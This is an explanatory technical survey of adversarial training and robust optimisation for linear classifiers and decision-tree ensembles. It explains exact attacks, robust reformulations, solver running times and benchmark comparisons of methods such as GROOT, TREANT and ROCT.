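Finding a spammer's best edit to a message is NP-hard when features are binary, even against a linear filter. But when features can take any real value and the attacker can change each one by at most ε, a short formula gives the best attack on a linear classifier, so adversarial training needs no search for adversarial examples. Finding the best weights can still take a lot of computing, and how much depends heavily on the solver.

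### The exact attack

Suppose a linear classifier with weights θ predicts class +1 when the score θ·*x* is positive and class −1 otherwise. On an example with label *y*, its margin is *y*(θ·*x*), which is positive if the prediction is correct. Each feature adds its own term to the score, so an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can choose each change separately. For an example of class +1, the attacker lowers features with positive weights by ε and raises those with negative weights by ε. Each change reduces the margin by ε times the absolute value of the weight, so the whole attack reduces it by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

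With weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This reduces the margin by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. If the margin was 1.0, it falls to 0.7, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e<sup>−margin</sup>), rises from 0.313 to 0.403.

The inner maximisation therefore disappears from the training problem, which becomes

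$$
\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1\big)\Big).
$$

This robust counterpart has only one term per example, as in ordinary logistic regression. If ε instead limits the straight-line distance from the original input, the length of the weight vector replaces the sum of absolute weights. In the example, the margin would then fall by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22.

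Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) study linear regression in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*. The attacker pushes the prediction further from the correct value, so an error of size |*r*| grows to |*r*| + ε‖θ‖₁. If ε‖θ‖₁ is 0.3, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.8, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64. They show that training against this attacker sets many weights to exactly zero, much like the lasso, a standard regression method that penalises absolute weights. They also prove that when there are more features than examples, and no example is a linear combination of the others, every small enough ε gives the same solution, which is the weights with the smallest ‖θ‖₁ that fit the training data perfectly.

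Iterative retraining would also be simple here. The best attack depends only on the label and the signs of the weights, so it moves all examples of one class in the same direction. If retraining leaves those signs unchanged, the attack oracle produces no new examples and retraining stops. As with spam, the retraining loss adds the losses on the original and attacked versions of an example (0.313 + 0.403 in the case above), so the result can still differ from the solution to the formula.

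### Why a convex problem can still be slow

The training problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and general-purpose software can handle it. CVXPY, a Python package, translates convex problems into a standard form and passes them to a generic solver. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, found that this approach can be extremely slow. When they tried to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic features, CVXPY had not converged after a day, while their specialised solver took less than five minutes.

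The generic solver is slow because the translation adds variables and hides the structure of the problem. With *n* examples and *d* features, Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that CVXPY's default solver needs about 4*n*(*n* + *d*)² operations per iteration, which is about 6.2 trillion for the wheat data. Their own solver needs roughly *nd*² or *n*²*d*, whichever is smaller, which is about 14 billion for the wheat data, or about 445 times fewer. The wheat data has only 504 rows, but it has many more features, and the generic solver's operation count grows roughly with the square of that larger number.

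They also timed smaller problems, including some runs in which CVXPY used MOSEK, a commercial solver. The times are in seconds:

| Features | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK | Tailored solver |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

The tailored solver was no faster with 30 features. With 30,000, it was 3.9 times as fast as the default solver and 2.4 times as fast as MOSEK. Both gaps are far smaller than the gap on the full wheat data, where Ribeiro and colleagues left out MOSEK because it requires a licence. The default solver's failure to finish within a day on that data may therefore be partly due to its own weakness, and a better generic solver might have finished.

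### Tailored solvers for regression and classification

Ribeiro and colleagues call the task linear adversarial training, but they solve it with specialised algorithms. For regression, they turn it into a series of ridge regressions. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, and its solution has an exact formula. The robust loss doesn't have this form because it squares a sum, (|*r*| + ε‖θ‖₁)². To separate the parts of the sum, they use an identity that holds for any positive *a* and *b*:

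$$
(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\ \frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}.
$$

The minimum is at η = *a*/(*a* + *b*). For *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, η is 0.625, and the two terms are 0.40 and 0.24. They add up to 0.64, which is 0.8². The identity extends to longer sums, so it can separate the individual weights too. With η fixed, only separate squares remain, and the problem is a ridge regression in which each example and each feature has its own importance. The algorithm is:

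1. Give all examples the same importance, and all features the same penalty.
2. Solve the ridge regression.
3. Use the new errors and weights to update the importance of each example and the penalty on each feature.
4. Return to step 2 until the solution stops changing.

A feature with a small weight receives a larger penalty in the next round, which pushes its weight further towards zero. This method is close to the boundary between the two strategies because it reuses an ordinary learner in every round, but changes how much each example counts without changing the example's features.

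The ridge formula requires solving a system of equations whose size can be either the number of features or the number of examples. For the wheat data, the solver can use a 504 × 504 matrix instead of a 55,067 × 55,067 one. If both numbers are large, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend conjugate gradient, an iterative method that solves each ridge regression approximately. Solving each one exactly would waste computation because the next round changes the problem. In one test, this version came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the lowest training loss after 100 iterations, while plain gradient descent on the robust loss was still 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000. The two methods needed a similar number of gradient evaluations per iteration.

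The logistic loss is not a square, so classification needs a different approach. The difficulty is that ‖θ‖₁ has a sharp corner wherever a weight is zero, and gradient descent converges slowly on functions with corners. Ribeiro and colleagues replace ε‖θ‖₁ with a new variable *t*. Apart from a scaling factor, their version is

$$
\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+\exp(t-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1 .
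$$

Increasing *t* only raises the loss, so at the best solution *t* equals ε‖θ‖₁ and the problem is the same as before. The loss is now smooth, and the corners appear only in the constraint. The solver takes a gradient step on θ and *t*, then moves them to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. This is projected gradient descent, as in the PGD attack, but it changes the classifier instead of the inputs.

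Smoothness improves the guaranteed rate of convergence. After *k* iterations, the gap to the lowest loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* for gradient descent on the original formula and 1/*k* for the smooth version. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, improves this to 1/*k*². If all the constants were 1, reducing the gap to 0.001 would take a million iterations at the first rate, 1,000 at the second and about 32 at the third.

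### How the solvers compare with deep-learning methods

The usual methods for neural networks are also simpler on a linear model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the sign of the gradient to move each feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear classifier, this single step is already the exact attack, so the extra steps of PGD would not strengthen it. The attack requires almost no computation because the signs of the weights are known. Any disadvantage of FGSM training must therefore come from slow convergence.

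Ribeiro and colleagues compared their classification solvers with FGSM training at ε = 0.01. Their solvers came closer to the lowest training loss in the same number of iterations. They plotted the results against iterations and did not report a comparison in seconds, but the number of iterations is a reasonable guide to computing time when each iteration uses all the data. On MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the gradient involves about 47 million pixel values, while the extra constraint step mainly requires sorting 784 weights. However, the solver may also try several step sizes per iteration, which adds some computation.

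Iteration counts are less informative for methods that update the classifier after each example. The tailored solver must then sort the weights at every update, which can take more computation than the gradient for one image. Ribeiro and colleagues' software also does this step in slow Python code, and the running time of its example-by-example versions rose quickly as the problems grew. FGSM training might therefore do better in a comparison by time. It might also be accurate enough, because a small remaining gap in training loss need not change predictions on new data.

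The experiments covered 13 real datasets, ranging in size from 60 locations in an air pollution study to the 60,000 MNIST images. None had both very many examples and very many features. The software requires all the data to fit in memory and doesn't use graphics processors. The classification solvers handle only two classes, so a problem with more classes has to be split into several two-class problems.

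Ribeiro and colleagues measured regression accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. They chose ε by a fixed rule and compared the robust model with a lasso whose penalty they had tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests candidate values on held-out data. On the unaltered wheat data, the robust model scored 0.35 and the lasso 0.38. Under an attack with a limit of 0.2, the robust model scored 0.20 on a diabetes dataset and the lasso 0.04. On a dataset about the age of abalone, the scores were 0.18 and −0.37, where a negative score means that the model did worse than always predicting the average. The scores were closer on diamond prices, at 0.64 and 0.61. The lasso was not trained on adversarial examples, so these results do not show whether the tailored solver would be more accurate than retraining with them.

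### When the attacker has a shared budget

Wasserstein distributionally robust logistic regression limits the average distance an attacker can move the inputs to ε, instead of limiting the distance for each example. The attacker can therefore leave most examples unchanged and move a few very far.

Suppose the classifier with weights (2, −1) has a margin of 1.0 on each of 100 examples, and distance means the largest change to any feature. With ε = 0.1, the attacker could use the whole budget on one example and move both of its features by 10. The margin on that example falls from 1 to −29 and its loss rises to about 29, so the average loss is 0.600. Moving every example by 0.1 would raise the average only to 0.403. As the attacker concentrates the budget on a smaller and smaller share of a large dataset, the average approaches 0.613, which is the original average loss of 0.313 plus ε‖θ‖₁.

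If the attacker cannot change labels, the worst-case loss always has this form:

$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+\exp(-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)\big)+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1 .
$$

This is logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute weights, so existing solvers can train the robust model without modification. If the attacker can also flip labels at a finite cost, the loss gains further terms and those solvers can no longer handle it. The developer then needs either a generic conic solver or a first-order (gradient-based) method written for the problem.

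### Reformulation against cutting planes

Operations researchers have compared full reformulation with cutting planes, their field's closest counterpart to iterative retraining. In *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016) note that Almir Mutapcic and Stephen Boyd reported impressive practical results with cutting planes, despite the method's exponential worst-case running time. According to the same paper, Dimitris Bertsimas, Iain Dunning and Miles Lubin found the same in a 2016 benchmark on linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

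Wiebe and Misener (2021), in *ROmodel*, describe a Python package that can solve the same robust problem either way. They timed both methods on four planning problems. Each problem had one version with a polyhedral uncertainty set, which has flat sides, and one with an ellipsoidal set, which is a stretched ball. They solved 30 instances of each problem with sets of different sizes. The median times, in milliseconds, were:

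| Problem | Uncertainty set | Reformulation | Cutting planes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Knapsack | Polyhedral | 54 | 272 |
| Knapsack | Ellipsoidal | 50 | 183 |
| Portfolio | Polyhedral | 50 | 276 |
| Portfolio | Ellipsoidal | 49 | 1,659 |
| Pooling | Polyhedral | 74 | 329 |
| Pooling | Ellipsoidal | 638 | 331 |
| Facility location | Polyhedral | 261 | 13,353 |
| Facility location | Ellipsoidal | not solved in 10 minutes | 31,275 |

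Reformulation was faster than cutting planes in six of the eight cases, by a factor of about 4 to 50. Cutting planes did better in the other two, both of which used ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. One was the pooling problem, which involves blending materials in shared tanks and is non-convex even without uncertainty. The other was the facility location problem, in which a planner chooses which facilities to build before demand is known, then decides which customers each one supplies. Cutting planes solved it in about 31 seconds, while reformulation failed to reach an optimal solution within ten minutes.

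Which method is faster depends on more than the shape of the uncertainty set. Changing from a polyhedral to an ellipsoidal set made cutting planes six times slower on the portfolio problem but somewhat faster on the knapsack problem. Reformulation seems to do best when the resulting problem still suits a fast solver, as it does for a linear classifier with a limit on each feature. But most of these problems took less than a second to solve, so the timings are weak evidence of which method would be faster on millions of training examples.

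### Repeated calls to the ordinary solver

With cutting planes, the problem grows in every round. The method of Ben-Tal and colleagues avoids this by replacing the uncertain data in each round and keeping the number of constraints fixed. For their simpler algorithm, they prove that the number of calls to the ordinary solver need not exceed

$$
\left\lceil\frac{G^2D^2}{\tau^2}\right\rceil .
$$

Here *D* is the largest distance between two permitted values of the uncertain data, *G* is the fastest rate at which any constraint can change with the data, and τ is the error allowed in each solver call. The average of all the solutions then satisfies every constraint to within 2τ for all permitted values of the data. If no robust solution exists, the algorithm may instead prove this.

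This formula does not include the number of features, but the limit still depends on it if *D* or *G* does. For example, a support vector machine might classify images of 784 pixels, each of which the attacker can change by up to 0.1. *D*, the largest distance between two altered versions of an image, is then 2 × 0.1 × √784 = 5.6. If the weight vector has a length of at most 1, then *G* is 1, and a τ of 0.1 gives a limit of 3,136 solver calls. Four times as many pixels would double *D* and quadruple the limit.

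The proof requires each constraint to be convex in the solution and concave in the uncertain data, and the set of permitted data must be convex. The margin constraints of a linear support vector machine meet the first two conditions because they are linear in both the weights and the inputs. The solver must also either satisfy all the constraints to within τ or establish that this is impossible. To minimise a loss, the developer turns it into a constraint with a target value, then searches for the lowest target that can be met.

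Ben-Tal and colleagues' second algorithm handles uncertainty sets that are not convex. It needs a procedure that finds the worst data for a given solution, like the attack oracle in RAD, the retraining method for spam filters. The algorithm uses this procedure to find data that is bad for all past solutions combined, with some random noise added, while RAD attacks only the latest filter. The guarantee holds with high probability. The limit on solver calls is higher than for the simpler algorithm, about *K* times as high for linear problems with ellipsoidal uncertainty in *K* directions.

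This approach is most useful when the reformulation would need a much slower solver, such as one for semidefinite programs. Ben-Tal and colleagues wrote in 2014 that solvers for quadratic programs could handle problems 100 to 1,000 times as large. The approach also helps with network flow problems, which have very fast solvers that no longer work once the robust constraints are added.

Ben-Tal and colleagues did not time their algorithms, but Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan later tested the approach on simulated portfolio problems with 100 to 700 variables. The approach took an average of 3.7 solver calls and cutting planes took 2.0, both far below the theoretical maximum. Each round took almost five seconds with either method. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan also tested two methods of their own, which replace each full solve with a small gradient update. These took about 1,000 iterations of roughly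 0.015 seconds each. Multiplying the averages gives total times of about 18 seconds for the approach of Ben-Tal and colleagues, 10 seconds for cutting planes, and 13 to 14 seconds for the gradient methods.

The fastest method depended on problem size, which the averages don't show. The methods that used full solves were much faster on small problems, but their times rose as the problems grew. With 700 variables, one of the gradient methods was the fastest of the four. The gradient methods were also clearly faster on the larger problems when the model of investment risk had 20 or more factors. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan argue that this matters for machine learning, where even one accurate solution of the ordinary problem can take too long. Batch-by-batch adversarial training has a similar advantage over iterative retraining.

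The theorem of Ben-Tal and colleagues shows that repeated use of an ordinary solver can produce a robust solution, which supports the basic idea behind retraining. It does not prove that RAD or PGD training will find one. The theorem applies to the average of all the solutions, while RAD keeps old adversarial examples and uses only the final model. PGD training usually keeps only the final model too, and neural networks violate the theorem's convexity assumptions. For a linear classifier, the margin of the averaged weights is the average of the margins, so if every solution classifies an example correctly, the averaged classifier does too. Averaging the weights of two neural networks that both classify an image correctly can produce a network that misclassifies it.

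## Decision trees: robust splitting rules against retraining

A short formula gives the worst attack on a linear classifier, and gradients lead to strong attacks on neural networks. Neither method works on decision trees, so adversarial examples take longer to compute and retraining requires more computation. However, an ordinary learner builds a tree one simple test at a time, and a specialised algorithm can account for the attacker in each test with little extra computation. The specialised algorithm can therefore require less computation than retraining.

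### Why attacks on tree ensembles are hard to compute

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests that each compare one feature with a threshold. A bank's tree might first test whether an applicant earns more than €30,000, then whether they have missed a payment, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Raising the applicant's income from €20,000 to €29,000 changes nothing, but raising it to €30,001 may reverse the decision. The gradient of the tree's output is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist, so PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the input.

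A single tree is still easy to attack, because the attacker can check each leaf to see whether it gives the wrong answer and whether an allowed change to the input would lead to it. A tree with four levels of tests has at most 16 leaves. But most applications combine many trees in an ensemble. In a random forest, the trees are independent and vote on the answer. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and sums the outputs. To fool an ensemble, the attacker needs one input that reaches suitable leaves in many trees, and the tests that lead to those leaves may contradict each other.

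*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding the smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it is NP-hard. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of either-or clauses can all be true together. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false, and the ensemble's score is the sum of these outputs. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13, while an input that fails just one scores 12 − 13 = −1. A fast method for finding an input with a positive score in any ensemble would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

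Ensembles in practical use may be easier to attack than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, the type of problem that SMA solves to train spam filters. The program has a binary variable for each distinct test and another variable for each leaf. Its constraints keep tests on the same feature consistent (an income below €20,000 is also below €30,000), select exactly one leaf per tree, and require the ensemble's prediction to change. The program grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow much faster.

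Kantchelian and colleagues' second attack is faster but approximate. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, until the prediction flips. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, trying every relevant change separately would take about 60 million tests per step, because about 15,000 altered inputs would each have to run through all 1,000 trees. They instead work out which single changes lead to each leaf, which requires visiting each of the 15,000 tests at most once.

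### Retraining with adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues used the fast attack to retrain a boosted ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, a form of adversarial training they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to try to fool the current ensemble. They then fitted the next tree to the original images and the new adversarial examples. Over 1,000 rounds, they generated more than 11 million adversarial examples but never trained on more than 24,000 images at once. Unlike RAD, adversarial boosting discards old adversarial examples and keeps the trees it has already built.

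The retrained ensemble was harder to fool than any of the other seven models in the study when the attacker tried to change as few pixels as possible. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original ensemble, a difference of one image out of 1,990. However, retraining made the ensemble significantly easier to fool when the attack minimised the size of the changes instead of the number of pixels.

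The solver had still not found an optimal attack on the retrained ensemble after a day on a six-core processor, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack found within an hour. More effective attacks may therefore exist. They used the exact method only for testing. Even at one second per attack, producing all the training examples with it would have taken about 137 days.

They do not report how long training took with the fast attack, but a rough estimate suggests that the attacks needed most of the computation. Halfway through the run, the ensemble had 500 trees with up to 63 tests each. Changing 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 images could require visiting those tests up to 10 billion times in a single round. Fitting the next tree requires examining about 110 million pixel values.

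### Scoring a split after the attack

An ordinary learner builds a tree from the top down. It tries many thresholds on every feature, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the process on each side. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of the examples is malicious, it equals 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better.

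In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) choose each split by its score after an attack. If the attacker can change a feature by up to ε, any example within ε of the threshold can end up on either side. The algorithm estimates the worst score the attacker could cause by moving these examples, then picks the split with the best estimate. It needs no attack oracle or additional training data.

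Each movable example doubles the number of possible arrangements, so Chen and colleagues use a heuristic that checks only four: no attack, all movable examples on the left, all on the right, and all switched to the opposite side. But the Gini impurity depends only on how many examples of each class are on each side, not on which ones. Three movable malicious examples can be arranged in eight ways but produce only four possible scores.

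Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use this to find the worst case with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, can handle attackers of both classes, but the formula is simplest when only malicious examples move. Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of benign and malicious examples fixed on the left, R₀ and R₁ the corresponding numbers on the right, and I₁ the number of movable malicious examples. The attacker does most damage by making the mix of classes the same on both sides, because the split then reveals nothing about the class. If *x* movable examples go left, this means

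$$
\frac{L_1+x}{L_0}=\frac{R_1+I_1-x}{R_0},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
x=\frac{L_0R_1+L_0I_1-L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}.
$$

Suppose 6 benign and 2 malicious examples are fixed on the left, 3 benign and 1 malicious are fixed on the right, and the attacker can place 3 more malicious examples on either side. The formula gives *x* = (6 + 18 − 6)/9 = 2, so the attacker sends two left and one right. The left side then has 6 benign and 4 malicious examples, and the right side has 3 and 2. Both sides are 60% benign, and the weighted impurity is 0.48, the same as without a split. If all three had stayed on the right, it would have been 0.429.

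With one example on the left, the impurity is 0.467, and with three it is 0.464. If all three examples start on the right, the four-case heuristic finds a worst score of 0.464 and misses the true worst score of 0.480. GROOT finds the true worst score in constant time, however many examples can move. If the formula gives a fraction, the algorithm checks the whole numbers on either side, which is enough because the score has a single peak.

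GROOT also tries more thresholds than an ordinary learner, because the set of movable examples changes at thresholds ε below and ε above each example's value. For an example at 3.3 with ε = 0.2, it tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, so the number of thresholds at most triples. After choosing a split, GROOT sends the movable examples to the sides where the attacker would put them, then builds the next level.

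### When later splits create new attacks

A greedy learner chooses one split at a time, but an attacker chooses a path through the finished tree. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the tree predicts a number, the loss is the squared error, and the seven training examples are labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary split predicts −1 on the left and 2 on the right, with a total loss of 2. If the attacker moves the example labelled 0 from left to right, the loss rises to 5. A learner that allows for this move predicts −1.5 and 1.6 instead, which reduces the loss under attack to 3.7.

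Splitting the right side again, on a feature that the attacker cannot change, gives leaves that predict 1 and 2. The attacker now does more damage by leaving the example labelled 0 on the left, where its loss is 1.5² = 2.25, than by moving it to the right, where its loss is 1. The total loss under attack is therefore 3.75, higher than before the split, instead of the 2.5 it would be if the attacker still moved the example. TREANT, the algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues, prevents this by adding a constraint for each attacked example, so that no later split can make a different path more damaging. Here the constraint raises the prediction of 1 to 1.5, and the loss under attack falls to 3.

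TREANT minimises the loss under attack directly with a numerical solver. It describes the attacker by a set of rules for changing the data and a total budget, part of which is used up each time a rule is applied. In the census data, for example, a person could claim up to four extra working hours a week for 100 units of the budget, or up to $2,000 more in capital gains for 50.

### Retraining against two specialised algorithms

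Calzavara and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of retraining with robust splitting. They strengthened adversarial boosting by replacing its fast attack with an exhaustive search for the most damaging adversarial examples, then compared it with Chen and colleagues' robust trees and a random forest of TREANT trees. The three datasets contained 6,497 wines, 30,000 credit card customers and 45,222 census records.

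Their main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the scores under attack for the smallest and largest budgets, with the same budget in training and testing:

| Data | Attacker's budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | TREANT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Census | 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
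| Census | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine | 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit | 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Retraining matched TREANT against weak attackers but fell behind as the attacker's budget grew. It usually did better than robust trees, although robust trees scored higher on the census data at the two middle budgets. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the poor results of robust trees to the four-case heuristic and the lack of protection against attacks that later splits make possible.

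Part of TREANT's lead may come from the type of ensemble. Adversarial boosting produces boosted trees, while Calzavara and colleagues put the TREANT trees in a random forest. In their tests of ordinary ensembles, random forests usually withstood attacks better than boosted trees. They do not report training times, so their results compare the methods only on accuracy.

### GROOT's running time and accuracy

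Vos and Verwer compare how the running times of the methods grow. Here *n* is the number of examples, *f* the number of features, *d* the depth of the trees, *r* the number of attack rules, *X* the solver time and *i* the number of retraining rounds:

| Method | Growth in running time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | *n* log *n* · 2<sup>*d*</sup> · *f* |
| GROOT | *n* log *n* · 2<sup>*d*</sup> · *f* |
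| Robust trees (Chen and colleagues) | *n*² · 2<sup>*d*</sup> · *f* |
| TREANT | *n*² · 2<sup>*d*</sup> · 2<sup>*r*</sup> · *f* |
| Retraining with the integer program | *n* log *n* · *X* · 2<sup>*d*</sup> · *f* |
| Retraining with the fast attack | *n* log *n* · *i* · *d* · 2<sup>*d*</sup> · *f* |

GROOT's running time grows at the same rate as an ordinary learner's, because sorting the examples still takes longer than scoring the splits. With 10,000 examples, *n*² is about 750 times *n* log₂ *n*. The *n*² for robust trees seems to refer to the version that moves examples across the threshold one by one, since Vos and Verwer say elsewhere that the four-case heuristic has the same complexity as GROOT. The factor 2<sup>*r*</sup> for TREANT may also be too high, because Calzavara and colleagues describe an implementation that generates only the attacks relevant to each split.

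Vos and Verwer timed GROOT, TREANT and the four-case heuristic on 14 small datasets, with single trees of depth 4 and an attacker who could change each feature by up to 0.1. GROOT was about 100 times as fast as TREANT on average and up to 1,000 times as fast on some datasets. The heuristic took about as long as GROOT. Ordinary trees were faster still, partly because they used highly optimised software. The percentages of test examples classified correctly under attack were:

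| Dataset | Examples | Features | Ordinary | Heuristic | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Blood transfusion | 748 | 4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Climate model | 540 | 18 | 74.8 | 84.4 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Cylinder bands | 277 | 37 | 60.3 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
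| Haberman | 306 | 3 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Parkinson's | 195 | 22 | 17.4 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Planning relax | 182 | 12 | 46.8 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 4.9 | 33.6 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 34.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| SPECTF | 267 | 44 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 71.9 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 11 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
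| Average | | | 55.9 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

These figures are exact because checking every leaf of a single tree finds any attack that exists, so empirical and certified accuracy are the same here. GROOT scored higher than TREANT on nine datasets and lower on four, often by less than the variation between test runs. The heuristic was only two percentage points behind on average, much better than in the tests by Calzavara and colleagues. The threat model may explain this, since Chen and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who can change every feature by the same amount in either direction.

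In a later version of the paper, Vos and Verwer (2021) also trained random forests and used two image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They report that GROOT takes seconds to minutes, while earlier robust methods can take hours.

### Exact robust trees

All these algorithms are greedy, so they can miss the best tree. Sometimes no single first split looks useful, even though two levels of splits would separate the classes. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) solves the whole training problem exactly for trees of a fixed depth. Its method, ROCT, counts a training example as an error if the attacker can move it to any leaf with the wrong label. This reduces the inner maximisation to a check over a few leaves, and the min-max problem becomes a single minimisation, known in robust optimisation as the robust counterpart.

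A solver chooses the feature and threshold for every test and the label for every leaf. Vos and Verwer tried mixed-integer linear programs and a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many logical conditions as possible. On trees of depth 3, the MaxSAT solver found good solutions first. The integer programs took about 1,000 seconds to catch up without a starting tree. When they started from a GROOT tree, they took about 10 or 100 seconds, depending on how they represented the thresholds.

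The best version of ROCT, an integer program that started from a GROOT tree, correctly classified an average of 73.5% of test examples under attack across eight datasets, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. ROCT's five other versions, GROOT and TREANT averaged between 69.2% and 72.9%. TREANT often ran out of time, and Vos and Verwer then replaced it with a model that always predicts the same class, so TREANT's average partly reflects its speed.

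Proving that a tree is optimal took much longer than finding a good one. Within two hours, the solver proved optimality only up to depth 2 on most datasets and up to depth 4 on some. Where it found a proof, the GROOT trees were usually within 5% of the best possible training accuracy under attack, and the worst reached about 87% of that optimum. Vos and Verwer expect ROCT to help on datasets with up to a few thousand examples and tens of features. On larger datasets, GROOT's speed seems worth the small loss in accuracy.

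They also derived a limit on the accuracy of any model under attack. If two examples have different labels and the attacker can make them identical, no model can classify both correctly. Pairing up as many such examples as possible gives a minimum number of errors. With ε = 0.1, this minimum means that no model can do better on the blood transfusion data than always predicting the more common class. That may explain why the robust methods gained nothing on that dataset in the earlier comparison.

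### Training and verification times in 2025

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight types of ensemble on six datasets. Three were small, with 178 wines, 351 radar signals (Ionosphere) and 1,000 German credit records. The other three, on incomes (Adult), malware and payment fraud, were larger, and the researchers capped each at 10,000 examples. They allowed each method 48 hours on one processor core per dataset, including the time to search for good settings and verify the models. They repeated each experiment seven times.

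They chose ε separately for each dataset so that about 10% of attacks would succeed against an ordinary random forest. The robust methods included forests built with GROOT, TREANT or the four-case heuristic. There were also two boosted ensembles: Robust Trees, which uses a version of the heuristic, and Robust Boost, which minimises a provable bound on the loss. Another forest trained on data with random noise. Each cell below gives the median accuracy under attack in per cent, then the training time in seconds:

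| Method | Wine | Ionosphere | German credit | Malware | Fraud | Adult |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary forest | 86 / 0.08 | 83 / 0.15 | 70 / 0.04 | 41 / 0.62 | 10 / 0.32 | 84 / 0.27 |
| Ordinary boosting | 84 / 0.10 | 80 / 0.19 | 66 / 0.22 | 45 / 1.86 | 3 / 2.20 | 81 / 0.35 |
| GROOT forest | 86 / 0.40 | 92 / 0.53 | 69 / 0.57 | 58 / 3.20 | 76 / 2.51 | 84 / 0.63 |
| Heuristic forest | 88 / 0.48 | 88 / 0.28 | 71 / 0.15 | 57 / 4.06 | 73 / 2.20 | 85 / 0.89 |
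| Noisy forest | 84 / 0.09 | 88 / 0.33 | 50 / 1.71 | – | – | – |
| TREANT forest | 77 / 539 | 88 / 2,905 | 66 / 1,443 | – | – | – |
| Robust Boost | 83 / 11.3 | 90 / 36.4 | 72 / 15.4 | 60 / 442 | 78 / 2,823 | 85 / 287 |
| Robust Trees | 87 / 0.24 | 80 / 0.29 | 70 / 0.37 | 46 / 14.1 | 41 / 3.14 | 85 / 0.35 |

Gerlach and colleagues excluded TREANT from the larger datasets because it consistently ran out of time, and the noisy forest because of time problems and other, unspecified issues. On the fraud data, Robust Boost took about 1,100 times as long to train as the GROOT forest and was two percentage points more accurate under attack. Gerlach and colleagues consider GROOT and the heuristic forest the most efficient methods for training.

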